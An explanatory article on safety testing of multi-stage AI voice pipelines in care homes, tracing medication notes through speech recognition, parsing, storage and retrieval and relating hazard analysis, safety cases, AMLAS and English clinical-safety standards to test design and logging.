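# Safety testing of multi-stage AI pipelines: speech recognition, parsing, storage and retrieval

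## What the pipeline does and what a safety case asks of its tests

Many AI products are pipelines, which are chains of components that each work on the output of the one before. A voice assistant in a care home, for example, turns a carer's speech into text, picks out the resident's name and the dose, stores them, and retrieves them hours later to answer a question. The components are called stages, and a hand-off is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. Testing a pipeline for safety means gathering evidence on whether the whole chain is fit for a use in which a mistake can hurt someone. The methods come from two fields that developed separately. In the 1990s, researchers on spoken dialogue systems (programs that people talk to) worked out how to score both the individual parts and the whole system. Safety engineers working on oil platforms, railways and aircraft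 established what else is needed to support a score before anyone relies on it.

### One note, stage by stage

Suppose a carer says, "Mrs Patel had fifteen millilitres of lactulose at nine, remind me to check on her at two." (Lactulose is a laxative syrup.) The table follows this note through a generic assistant with the same stages as a prototype described in *Evaluating a Multi-Agent Voice-Enabled Smart Speaker for Care Homes* (Dehghani, Kureshi and colleagues, 2026).

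| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Sound from the microphone | The sentence as text |
| Parsing | The text | Resident: Patel. Category: medication. Statement: 15 ml lactulose at 09:00. Reminder: check on resident at 14:00 |
| Storage | The parsed fields | A database row with resident identifier, timestamp, category and statement |
| Retrieval and answer | A later question, such as "What has Mrs Patel had today?", and the stored rows | A spoken answer: fifteen millilitres of lactulose, at nine |
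| Scheduling | The reminder fields | A calendar entry, and a spoken reminder at 14:00 |

The device starts recording when it detects a wake word. The recogniser then outputs its best guess at the words. In the prototype, the recogniser is a version of the Whisper speech model adapted to noisy rooms and varied accents.

Parsing is harder than it looks in the table. The carer never said "morning" or "afternoon", so the parser must infer that nine means 09:00 and two means 14:00, that "her" is Mrs Patel, and that one sentence contains both a record and an instruction. The prototype uses a large language model for this, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. It then checks each record against a fixed list of required fields and rejects incomplete ones before they reach the database.

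The database row carries a resident identifier, so the pipeline has to match "Mrs Patel" in the text to one particular person. If the home has two Mrs Patels, it may pick the wrong one. A dose filed under the wrong resident is a hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to harm. It is a hazard even if nobody acts on it.

After parsing, the reminder goes to a scheduler, which checks the time and writes a calendar entry, while the record stays in the database until someone asks about it. The prototype answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds the relevant stored records and a language model writes the answer from them. The search can match words (sparse retrieval), compare numerical encodings of meaning (dense retrieval), or combine the two. The language model can still misstate a record that the search found correctly.

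### Scoring the parts and scoring the whole

A stage-level measurement scores one stage by comparing its output with a reference output, which is what the stage should have produced. Human annotators decide the reference output, or it follows from how the tester built the case. The tester can give a parser clean reference input, such as a human transcript, or the recogniser's actual output, errors included. The two inputs give different scores, so readers can't interpret a parsing score without knowing which one the tester used. An end-to-end measurement scores the final result given the original input, for example whether the right reminder sounded at two after the carer spoke.

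A pipeline can produce a bad outcome even when its stages score well. Suppose the recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen", one wrong word in seventeen, for an error rate just under 6%. The parser extracts 50 ml, the database stores it, the search finds the right row, and the spoken answer matches that row. Every stage after the first has handled its input correctly. But a carer on the evening shift who asks what Mrs Patel had will hear "fifty millilitres" and may well pour the same amount again. Dehghani and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in user testing with care workers, where transcription errors or ambiguous phrasing led to wrong or missed retrievals although the individual components worked as intended.

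Suppose instead that two o'clock passes and no reminder sounds. An end-to-end test records the failure but doesn't identify which component caused it. The recogniser may have dropped the second half of the sentence, the parser may have taken "remind me" for part of the note, or the scheduler may have booked the reminder for two in the morning. Each fault needs a different repair. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), who present *SETA*, a method for tracing faults in systems made of several neural networks, describe this limit of end-to-end tests and also point out that tests of isolated components miss faults that arise from their interaction.

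Testing a pipeline's stages both separately and together predates large language models. In February 1992, teams funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested systems that answered spoken questions about flights. *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues, 1992) reports separate scores for recognising the speech, understanding the language and doing the whole job from speech to answer. On the 687 answerable queries, the recognisers got between 6.2% and 13.8% of words wrong, which left at least one error in 34.6% to 60.1% of the utterances. The weighted error ranged from 30.1% to 75.4% for language understanding and from 43.7% to 90.2% for the complete spoken systems. These ranges cover different sets of systems, so subtracting one from another does not show how much error speech input adds.

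The organisers counted a false answer twice and a missing answer once, which implies that a wrong answer is worse than none. A system that refused every question would have an error score of 100%, so the worst spoken system, at 90.2%, did only slightly better than one that never answered. In a care home, the same judgement separates safe deferral, where the system asks, waits or declines on doubtful input, from unsafe failure, where it acts wrongly without signalling doubt or silently omits something it should have done. Counting a wrong answer twice may be reasonable when the result is a wrong flight, but it seems far too lenient when the result is a wrong dose.

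Polifroni, Seneff and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluation Methodology for a Telephone-Based Conversational System*, put the two kinds of score side by side for a single system. This was JUPITER, a weather line at MIT that the public could ring free of charge. They scored the components separately but warned that, because the parts interact in the running system, it can be "inaccurate or even impossible to evaluate them individually". In March 1998 they added many words to the recogniser's vocabulary. They were worried that this kind of change might damage understanding in a way that word accuracy would not reveal, so they compared the old and new versions at three levels:

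| | Words wrong | Sentences with an error | Utterances misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recogniser | 21.7% | 42.5% | 31.7% |
| New recogniser | 16.4% | 34.4% | 23.8% |

Only the last column shows that the worry was unfounded. The gap between the last two columns represents the roughly one utterance in ten that contained a recognition error but still came out with the right meaning. For example, changing "a thunderstorm" to "the thunderstorm" makes no difference to a weather service. Which errors are harmless depends on the task. In a care note, the errors that matter are those in the critical fields, meaning the pieces of information that can cause harm if they are wrong: a name, a dose, a time, a "not".

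JUPITER's understanding score compared the parse of the recogniser's output with the same parser's parse of a human transcript, so it missed any mistake the parser made on both. Polifroni and colleagues called their method end-to-end, but it does not meet the stricter definition used here because it checks neither the database lookup nor the spoken reply, for which they had other tools.

Other groups in the same decade named the two approaches and tried to join them. Simpson and Fraser (1993), in *Black box and glass box evaluation of the SUNDIAL system*, divided their metrics into those that treat a dialogue system as a closed box and those that measure its parts. Walker and Litman, in *PARADISE*, set out to estimate how much each factor contributes to a system's overall performance, which they judged by user satisfaction. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*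 (2019), users filled in a questionnaire at the end of the dialogue, and the model learned to predict their satisfaction from task success and the costs of the dialogue. Satisfaction is a sensible target for train timetables or email, but not for medication doses, because a carer can be entirely satisfied with a quick, fluent answer that gives the wrong dose.

### From a score to a claim

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews how six UK industries (cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways) justify the safety of their systems. Over about twenty years, UK regulators had moved from prescribing technical requirements towards setting goals, leaving manufacturers and operators to show that they had met them. Accidents drove much of this change. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, a public inquiry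 under Lord Cullen led to a formal requirement for safety cases offshore. Cullen thought a safety case should first assure the operators themselves that they had been thorough, and only then satisfy the regulator.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is one kind of assurance case, and engineers write others about properties such as security. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in England, defines the parts of these arguments and a common way of drawing them. A claim is a proposition, such as "the system tolerates the failure of any single component". An argument is a connected series of claims in which the lower ones support the higher. The lowest claims are supported by evidence, such as test results, analyses and records. In the notation, the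 symbol for a test report only refers to the report and does not state a claim.

That last convention changes what a tester has to do. If a recogniser gets 95% of words right, that figure does not by itself support any claim about Mrs Patel. A safety case might claim that, when staff in this home dictate medication notes, the assistant does not store a dose under the wrong resident without first asking the speaker to confirm. The argument might rest on three smaller claims: the recogniser outputs the right name or flags its output as doubtful; the parser links the name to the right identifier or stops to ask; and the database writes the row under that identifier. Once these claims are written down, the tester can see that the 95% is nearly irrelevant, since it mostly reflects words like "had" and "of". The tester instead needs to measure the share of names that the recogniser gets wrong without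 a flag, in medication notes spoken by the people who will use the device, in the rooms where they will use it.

Even good scores on all three would leave a gap. A safety case that rests one claim on three others also asserts that the three together are enough, which can be false. For example, a parser's score on clean transcripts doesn't measure what happens when the recogniser supplies a garbled name that matches another resident's. A safety case for a pipeline therefore needs end-to-end tests as evidence about whether the three claims together support the fourth. It also needs stage-level tests, which provide evidence about each part and show where to look when the whole pipeline fails.

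A claim also holds only in a stated context, as SCSC insists, and JUPITER shows how much the context can matter. Before the public line opened, its recogniser got 10% of words wrong on spontaneous speech from members of the research group. That figure was correct for colleagues in a laboratory, but the error rate roughly tripled when Polifroni and colleagues let the public ring in. A year later the rate had fallen to 7.6% on recordings from which the researchers had removed noise, clipped speech and unknown words. The 16.4% in the table above comes from a test set that kept them in, which is closer to the conditions in a care-home lounge with the television on.

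Reviewers probe a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons that, if true, would undermine a claim or its evidence. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone that must be able to fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is "unless there is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up". For the care assistant, "unless two residents share a surname" would undermine the claim, and "unless the reference outputs are wrong" would undermine the evidence. The second has a precedent. In the 1992 flight tests, the organisers changed the annotations for 125 of the 971 test utterances, almost 13%, after the competing teams queried the scoring.

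Without that kind of search, a safety case can become mere paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled the lengthy safety case that contractors produced in 2004–05 for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. It declared the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not" and missed obvious risks. The official review recommended the name "risk cases" instead. Sujan and colleagues take a similar view in healthcare and would use the document more to lay out risks than to demonstrate that they are acceptable. They also point out that there is little evidence on whether safety cases improve safety.

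England nonetheless expects safety cases for health software, including software for care homes. Standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and its official entry, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), lists adult social care within its scope. Its companion, DCB0160, covers the organisations that deploy the software. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, DCB0129 requires manufacturers to produce a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. For now, health and care bodies have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the standards, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains, though future revisions will probably draw on stronger powers. The review came about partly because the current text does not deal adequately with AI and ambient voice technology. Its consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

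## From hazards to a requirement for each stage

The claims in a safety case must be testable, and they come from an analysis of what could go wrong. Safety engineers do this analysis in a fixed order. They define the system's purpose and the limits of its use, list the ways people could be harmed, work back to the hazards, and check every hand-off for errors that could cause those hazards. They write a measurable requirement for each stage and for the whole system only after these steps. A tester who starts with the recogniser instead will probably write a requirement about word accuracy, because that is the usual measure for recognisers.

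Suppose a carer tells the assistant, "Remind me to give Mrs Ali fifteen milligrams at two."

### Use, harms and hazards

The statement of use might be that care staff in one home dictate reminders about medicines already on a resident's chart, and that they check the chart before giving any medicine. The assistant doesn't choose medicines or doses, and residents and visitors don't use it. Each of these limits removes some hazards from the analysis, but each is an assumption that can fail. If the reminders are nearly always right, staff may stop checking the chart. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, want analysts to take account of human oversight when they decide what a component must achieve. They also want analysts to consider automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking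 it.

Mrs Ali could get too much medicine, too little, the wrong medicine, a dose at the wrong hour, two doses or none, and another resident could get her medicine. The hazards that could lead to these harms include a reminder with the wrong dose and a record under the wrong name.

Aftab's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (2025), describes how a defect leads to injury. A fault is a latent defect, such as a recogniser trained on too few accents. It causes a failure, here the output "fifty" instead of "fifteen". The failure creates a hazard, a reminder to give fifty milligrams, and harm follows if a carer acts on it. A safeguard can break this chain at any point, so the home doesn't need a perfect recogniser as long as something stops the wrong dose from reaching Mrs Ali.

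The effort a hazard deserves depends on its severity and likelihood. The NHS matrix that Aftab uses scores the combination from 1 to 5. A hazard whose worst outcome is catastrophic scores at least 3 ("undesirable"), and unless its likelihood is "very low" it scores at least 4, which makes control mandatory. A threefold overdose of a mild laxative may mean an unpleasant night, while the same overdose of a strong opioid could kill. The carer didn't say which medicine she meant, so the analyst should assume the most dangerous one on the home's charts.

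### Guide words at the hand-offs

Engineers use guide words to make the search for errors systematic. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a design and ask what would happen if it departed from the intention in that way. SHARD, a variant for software, applies its own guide words to each flow of information. "Omission" means that something expected doesn't arrive, and "commission" that something arrives which nobody intended. "Early" and "late" concern timing, and "value" means that the content is wrong. For the reminder, the search might begin like this:

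| Hand-off | Omission | Value | Early or late | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer to recogniser | The carer doesn't name the medicine | The carer misreads the chart | The carer speaks before recording starts | The television adds words |
| Recogniser to parser | The text stops before "at two" | "Fifty" replaces "fifteen" | The text arrives after the carer has left the room | The text includes a sentence nobody spoke |
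| Parser to storage and scheduler | The medicine field is empty | 02:00 replaces 14:00 | The entry arrives after two o'clock | A retry sends the reminder twice |
| Storage to retrieval | The search misses the row | The row has another Ali's identifier | The row appears after a colleague has asked | The search also returns a cancelled reminder |

Duplicates fall under commission, and a record attached to the wrong person falls under value. Both are worth asking about separately at every hand-off, because an otherwise correct record can still be a duplicate or belong to someone else.

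Software testers are most likely to leave out the top row. The carer's sentence doesn't name a medicine or say whether "two" is morning or afternoon, and it may fit more than one resident. Even a flawless transcript would leave these three critical fields unsettled, so the pipeline needs a requirement that the assistant ask about them.

### Four errors followed forward

HAZOP starts from a deviation in the system and is used to find its causes in the components. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from a component's failure to its effect on the system. A failure mode is the specific way something fails, such as "replaces a number with one that sounds similar" rather than "poor accuracy". FMEA alone could easily miss the unnamed medicine, since no component has failed. It is better at showing how far an error travels and which safeguards it passes.

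**"Fifteen" becomes "fifty".** As with Mrs Patel's laxative, every later stage handles the wrong number correctly. A check for implausible doses won't help, because fifty milligrams is a normal dose of many medicines. Comparing the dose with Mrs Ali's chart would catch the error. Reading the dose back to the carer might also catch it, but the carer could mishear "fifty" as "fifteen", so the assistant should say "five zero" or show the number on a screen. The recogniser must output the dose as spoken or mark it as doubtful. The pipeline as a whole must not put a dose in a reminder until the assistant has matched it to the chart or the carer has confirmed it digit by digit.

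**"Two" becomes 2 a.m.** The transcript is correct, but the parser interprets "two" as 2 a.m. instead of 2 p.m. The reminder goes off twelve hours late, when the night staff know nothing about it. Always choosing the next two o'clock works when a carer speaks at ten in the morning, but if they speak at nine in the evening about the following afternoon, the next two o'clock is 2 a.m. The parser therefore has to produce a full date and time or ask for one, and the tester has to try the same sentence at different hours of the day.

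**The record goes to another Ali.** The parser passes on only the surname, and the database returns the first match. The intended Mrs Ali has no reminder, and another resident has one for a medicine that may not be hers. Reading back "fifteen milligrams for Mrs Ali at two" won't reveal the error, because it matches what the carer said. The read-back has to include a first name or a room number. Storage has to refuse any record that doesn't have exactly one resident identifier, and write every other record once, with all fields unchanged.

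**Nobody can find the record later.** At half past one a colleague takes over and asks what Mrs Ali is due that afternoon. The row exists, but the search misses it and the assistant answers, "Nothing," so the colleague has no reason to look further. It would be safer for the assistant to say that it found no record and that the colleague should check the chart. Retrieval also has to distinguish planned doses from doses given, because confusing them could hide a missed dose. The retrieval stage therefore needs a limit on the share of existing records it misses, and a stricter limit on misses that lead the assistant to report that nothing is due.

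### How a system requirement reaches a component

"Output the dose as spoken or mark it as doubtful" is still not something that an engineer can train or test a model against. AMLAS, the York method, covers that translation and the work that follows. It has six steps, shown here for the recogniser:

1. **Scoping.** The team takes the safety requirements of the whole system and decides what the component must contribute to each. The result doesn't mention any technology or metric. The sentence about the dose is at this level.
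2. **Requirements.** The team turns that sentence into measurable properties of the model. A performance requirement might limit the share of doses that come out wrong and unmarked. A robustness requirement might say that the limit must hold with the television on, from across the room, and for every accent among the staff.
3. **Data.** The team specifies what recordings it needs, considering their relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It then assembles separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
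4. **Learning.** Developers build the model, record the reasons for their choices, and test it on the internal set.
5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement, using data that the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** The team connects the model to the other components and runs realistic scenarios through the complete system. It also keeps a log of the errors it expects, both in the model's outputs and in the inputs that other components send it.

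Each step also produces part of the safety argument, and a bad result at any step can require the team to return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) reports 34 pieces of safety evidence from applying AMLAS to a pedestrian-detection component for emergency braking.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Hawkins and colleagues start with a car that is 50 metres from a crossing and must identify the pedestrians there in their correct positions. A vision model draws boxes on images, so they translate this into a requirement that no box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would contain the pedestrian. They refine this further, with example figures of 5 pixels for position and 0.93 for accuracy in detecting that someone is present. They also warn against treating all errors alike, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading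 it as 70. The same applies to the speech recogniser, where changing "fifteen" to "fifty" can do more harm than dropping the "me" from "remind me", although each counts as one word error.

The measure also needs a limit, and AMLAS does not supply one. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving the acceptable risk from the performance of an existing system, from standards, or from the views of experts and users. A care home could compare the assistant with its current handover notes if someone has counted the errors in those notes.

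A component also doesn't have to meet the whole system's target on its own. In one of their examples, a pedestrian detector can't reach 80% accuracy on every frame, so the car uses the majority result over several frames. A carer says the sentence only once, so the assistant depends on the read-back for a second chance to get the dose right.

AMLAS has two limits when applied to a pipeline. First, it focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before release. A supplier who rents a large language model for parsing has no control over the original training data and so can carry out the third and fourth steps only in part. Second, AMLAS covers one component at a time and assumes that the requirements given to that component are right. If the hazard analysis never mentioned the second Mrs Ali, a team could apply AMLAS faultlessly to the recogniser,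 the parser and the search component and still overlook her.

### The argument tree

Once the requirements exist, each becomes a claim in the safety case. The top claim for the reminder could be that, when care staff in this home dictate medication reminders, fewer than one in a thousand ends in an unsafe failure. The number is only an illustration, and dividing it among the stages requires an error budget. Below the top claim, the tree has a branch for each stage and one for the combination:

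| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The recogniser outputs the dose as spoken or marks it as doubtful | Recordings of staff on the home's own devices, with pairs like fifteen and fifty scored separately | Unless the recordings leave out agency staff |
| Parsing | The parser settles on one resident, medicine, dose and time, or asks | Scores on human transcripts and on the recogniser's real output | Unless the annotators also guessed that "two" meant 14:00 |
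| Storage and scheduling | The system saves one row and one calendar entry, under the right identifier, with every field unchanged | Comparison of each entry with the parser's output, including after network failures | Unless the home later merges or renames residents' records |
| Retrieval | The assistant finds the reminder or admits that it found nothing | Questions in the staff's own words about records known to exist | Unless months of real notes make the search harder than it was in the test |
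| Combination | The four claims above are enough | End-to-end tests that start from speech | Unless carers confirm read-backs without listening |

The tester can respond to each defeater on this list. For example, if agency staff are missing from the recordings, the tester can record some, or the home can narrow the claim to permanent staff and keep everyone else off the device. The last defeater is harder to remove, since carers who know they are being tested will probably listen more carefully than they do on a busy day.

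### Two clinical assistants analysed this way

Aftab applies a similar process to several healthcare assistants. The thesis begins with a taxonomy of failures, sorted by the part of the system where they appear: recognition, understanding, decision-making, response generation, the interface and the hardware. Users and their surroundings are treated as sources of causes, since a strong accent is not a failure of the speaker. One entry is the substitution of similar-sounding words, with the example of "Benazepril" (for blood pressure) transcribed as "Benadryl" (for allergies). The taxonomy helps an analyst get from a guide word to likely causes. If the parser outputs a wrong value, the analyst can look for too little training data, mislabelled examples or an error passed on by the recogniser. The taxonomy has no category for a database or a search component, so an analyst studying a record-keeping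 assistant has to add those.

The example closest to Mrs Ali's reminder is a prototype text chatbot for women with diabetes in pregnancy. It calculates a daily insulin dose by multiplying the woman's weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the trimester. Aftab applied guide words to every message in the conversation and used "other than" to identify the case of a user who gives her weight in pounds. If the chatbot reads 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, it calculates about 139 units for a woman in her third trimester instead of 63. Aftab rated this gross overdose catastrophic, and it occurs even though the chatbot's arithmetic is correct.

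Aftab derived requirements at three levels from this analysis. At the system level, the chatbot must ask for the user's weight in kilograms and have her confirm her weight and trimester before it calculates anything. The language model must extract both with an F1 score of at least 95% (F1 combines missed and false extractions in one figure). The training and validation data must include examples in both units. The three levels are useful because each can catch errors that another misses. The 95% threshold is less convincing because Aftab justifies it only as a high target, and an F1 score doesn't distinguish a harmless error from one that doubles the dose.

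In the chatbot's safety argument, Aftab also marked as unsupported the claim that the model manages its own uncertainty. The prototype had no mechanism to stop a wrong but plausible value from getting past both the range check and the user. Marking the gap is good practice because it lets a reviewer see which claim lacks support.

Aftab also tested a possible remedy. A classifier trained to sort sentences into 25 medical symptoms got 99.4% of 1,000 held-out sentences right, but it also assigned symptoms to questions unrelated to medicine, labelling one about a microwave warranty "skin issue". To measure the model's uncertainty, Aftab ran each sentence through it 100 times with random parts switched off and calculated the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across the symptoms. Mean entropy was 0.098 for the medical sentences and 2.025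 for 1,000 unrelated ones, so a pipeline could use an entropy threshold to send most unrelated sentences to a human. But a question about a microwave warranty is an easy case. "Give Mrs Ali fifty milligrams" is exactly the kind of sentence a care assistant's parser is built to handle, so there is little reason to think its entropy would rise.

The main case study is a voice agent already in use in several NHS trusts, which Aftab calls Hinata. It telephones patients after cataract surgery, asks about five warning symptoms such as severe pain and flashing lights, and decides whether they need a clinical review. Aftab drew the flows of information and applied the SHARD guide words to each. Most of the failures that could lead to clinical hazards began where the software interprets the patient's words. Several others began with the human supervisor, who reviews calls that go off course. A person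 who checks the output is another hand-off, so the same guide words apply. The supervisor might enter nothing, enter a decision too early, or enter the wrong value. Aftab's recommendations included locking the form until the call summary is ready.

The case study is modest evidence that the method works. Aftab interviewed three people who knew the system, one technical and two clinical, in two sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. They could judge whether the hazards were realistic, but such interviews can't show how many hazards the analysis missed or whether patients became safer.

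### What the English standards expect

Both of England's clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their software, require a risk assessment. DCB0129 also requires the manufacturer to appoint a clinical safety officer. Separate assessments make sense in Mrs Ali's case because a supplier can foresee that two residents might share a surname, but only the home knows that they do.

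The versions in force during the 2026 review, 4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160, date from 2018. NHS England held eleven focus groups on them in 2025, and all identified both AI and complex interactions between systems as gaps. The duty attached to these versions is still only to "have regard to" them, but the powers to impose a stronger one are in force. The underlying law has used the words "must comply" since 7 July 2025, and since 5 February 2026 it has allowed the duty to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, already describes compliance as "legally required". A supplier would be wise to treat it as such, whatever the precise legal position.

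NHS England gives more specific advice on ambient scribes, which turn conversations into clinical notes. The third version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, published on 29 July 2026, covers care homes as well as hospitals. NHS England asks adopters for a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan, and tells them to obtain the supplier's DCB0129 documents. The guidance lists missing, incorrect and delayed information as clinical hazards, which correspond to omission, value and late. Duplicates are not on the list, so a care home that copied it into its hazard log would have to add them.

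On the same day, the medical devices regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), clarified which of these products it regulates. According to its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), software that turns a conversation into structured data for a clinician to review and confirm is not a medical device. An agent is a medical device if it saves records without review, decides which tests a patient needs and orders them. The care-home assistant falls between the two because it may save a record and set a reminder that no clinician has reviewed, but it doesn't decide on treatment. None of the guidance's nine examples matches it, so its supplier should ask the MHRA whether it is a medical device.

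The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that not all of these products will count as medical devices. Suppliers previously needed a basic (Class I) device registration to join the NHS's list of ambient voice products. With that requirement gone, more depends on the person who reads the output. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, makes users responsible for reviewing and approving the software's output before relying on it for care. A carer with her hands full may do this only by saying "yes" when a device across the room reads the output back. A home that relies on this review as a safeguard needs to measure how often carers notice when the read-back is wrong.

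## Collecting test cases and recording every hand-off

The safety argument for Mrs Ali's reminder needs evidence about each stage and about the whole pipeline. Testers can get most of this evidence from one set of interactions if they record the data passed at every hand-off. Without that record, they have to run a separate test for each stage.

### What to log

Every interaction needs an identifier that each stage copies into its own output. The table below uses the earlier example of Mrs Patel's lactulose note, in which "fifteen" was misheard as "fifty" and a colleague asked about it that evening. The first two columns show what the log might hold, and annotators add the third afterwards.

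| Item | Logged value | Reference output |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | N-0412, carer C07, 3 March, 09:20 | |
| Audio | The recording as the recogniser received it | |
| Transcript | "Mrs Patel had fifty millilitres of lactulose at nine"; confidence in "fifty": 0.58 | "fifteen" in place of "fifty" |
| Parsed fields | Patel; medication; lactulose 50 ml; 09:00 | Patel; medication; lactulose 15 ml; 09:00 |
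| Stored row | Row 8831, resident R22, 50 ml, source N-0412 | The same row with 15 ml |
| Later question | N-0431: "What has Mrs Patel had today?" | The same words |
| Retrieved records | Row 8831 at rank 1, row 8790 at rank 2, with search scores | Row 8831 only |
| Final action | Spoken answer: "fifty millilitres of lactulose, at nine" | "Fifteen millilitres of lactulose, at nine" |
| Versions | Recogniser, parser and its prompt, database schema, search index, client libraries | |

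With this trace, the tester can score the parser's 50 ml both against what the carer said (wrong) and against the text the parser received (right). To score the parser on clean input as well, the tester runs the reference transcript through the same version of the parser. The tester can later use the logged confidence to check whether a threshold of 0.6 would have made the assistant ask about the dose, and how many correct notes would have triggered the same question.

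The evening question has its own identifier, so the stored row must point back to the note it came from. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice memory assistant for people with memory loss that works this way. Each record holds the time, the speaker, their exact words, a summary and a pointer to the transcript. When a user corrects a record, the assistant adds a revision and keeps the original, so a tester could still find the error after a carer had corrected it.

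Jawaid and colleagues also log the state of each recording as created, uploaded, queued, processing, processed or failed. Without those states, a retry after a network fault may skip the recording or store it twice. Testers also need failed and rejected recordings in the log because, if the recogniser discards unclear audio and the log omits it, all later scores cover only the clearer speech. Dehghani and colleagues logged both accepted and rejected audio in their care-home trials.

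Versions matter because suppliers change components without asking the tester. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) report that one model was replaced by its successor during data collection, and that a faulty software library silently corrupted the audio they sent to another. They recommend reporting library versions, model endpoints and dates, and checking that the transmitted data decodes to the intended recording. They also discovered that one platform had kept the children's recordings they uploaded. A home that logs everything accumulates health data, so it needs to track where each copy goes.

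### OneVoice, a checked format for hand-offs

Speech tools tend to produce output in their own formats, and converting between them can lose the link between a word and its speaker or time. *OneVoice* (Charugundla, Liu and Xiong, 2026) proposes a shared record for a whole session, with fixed identifiers for sessions, speakers and turns. It stores the raw transcript, a cleaned version and a phonetic version separately, so none overwrites another. The record also includes the source and completeness of each text or phonetic annotation. In a care home, a similar completeness label could distinguish a note that contains no reminder from one that nobody checked for reminders.

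A validator checks the record before it moves on. For example, it checks that each word's start and end times fall within its turn and that each speaker identifier exists. It returns a faulty record to the component that produced it. In the experiments, a record could go through up to three rounds of repair.

Charugundla and colleagues tested the format with three language models. In one task, two agents listed speech errors and behaviours in recordings of children, and a third combined the lists. When the agents invented their own formats, GPT-5 mini reported 1,151 events, compared with the 206 marked by annotators, and its F1 score was 0.27. OneVoice raised this to 0.87, with almost no further gain from the validator. A second task required agents to link individual sounds to the words containing them. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on these links rose from 82% to 95% with the validator.

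On the second task, however, GPT-5.4 mini's F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.48 with the format alone and reached only 0.59 with the validator. The scoring compared numbers of events, so an agent could get credit for reporting the right number of events even if they were the wrong ones. A validator of this kind checks consistency, so an incorrect "fifty millilitres" would pass if its timestamps were in order. The format also does not cover database rows or search results, which a care-home log would have to add.

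### Ordinary cases and dangerous ones

Testers need cases that resemble ordinary use, in ordinary proportions, to estimate how often the assistant fails. They also need the cases most likely to break it, so that they can find faults. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats these as distinct types of testing. It bases its reliability estimates on an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input will occur in use. A care home could draft a profile by counting its existing notes by category, shift and member of staff, then correct it after a supervised pilot.

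A sample drawn this way will contain few of the cases that matter most. If one note in 200 concerns a resident who shares a surname with another, 300 ordinary notes will include one or two. So the tester adds, say, 100 such notes and reports their results separately. Suppose the assistant handles all 300 ordinary notes correctly and files 20 of the 100 added ones under the wrong person. The pooled failure rate is 5%, but the separate rates are 0% for the ordinary sample and 20% for the added notes. Since shared surnames occur in 0.5% of notes, this fault alone would misfile about one note in a thousand, which is the entire allowance suggested for Mrs Ali's reminders.

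Dehghani and colleagues put misleading or ambiguous wording into some of their 330 transcripts and counted those transcripts in the overall scores. Their best model's score of 89% for recognising reminders therefore depends partly on how many hard cases they included.

### Scripted, spontaneous and synthetic speech

Scripts let a tester cover every resident's name and every easily confused pair, such as fifteen and fifty. The script also serves as the reference transcript, except where a speaker misreads it. But people speak more clearly when they read. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best recogniser gets about 2% of words wrong on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. A scripted test can show that the recogniser confuses two doses, but it will probably underestimate the error rate in a busy corridor.

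Spontaneous speech from staff at work is the best basis for estimating a failure rate, but it is expensive to annotate and contains few examples of rare cases. A useful compromise is to give carers a situation ("Mrs Ali has refused her two o'clock tablet") instead of a sentence to read aloud, and let them choose their own words.

Synthetic speech costs almost nothing, but testing only with it can understate a recogniser's errors. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that the Whisper Large V3 recogniser got 3.7% of words wrong on synthetic audio and 21.7% on real children's speech. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), the error rates were 2.1% on synthetic speech and 16.4% on real speech, though that recogniser had been trained on synthetic data, which gave it an advantage on the synthetic test. For Nigerian-accented English, *Better Retrieval,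 Worse Robustness* (2026) found error rates of 17.1% on synthetic speech and 28.9% on real speech, but the two sets contained different sentences.

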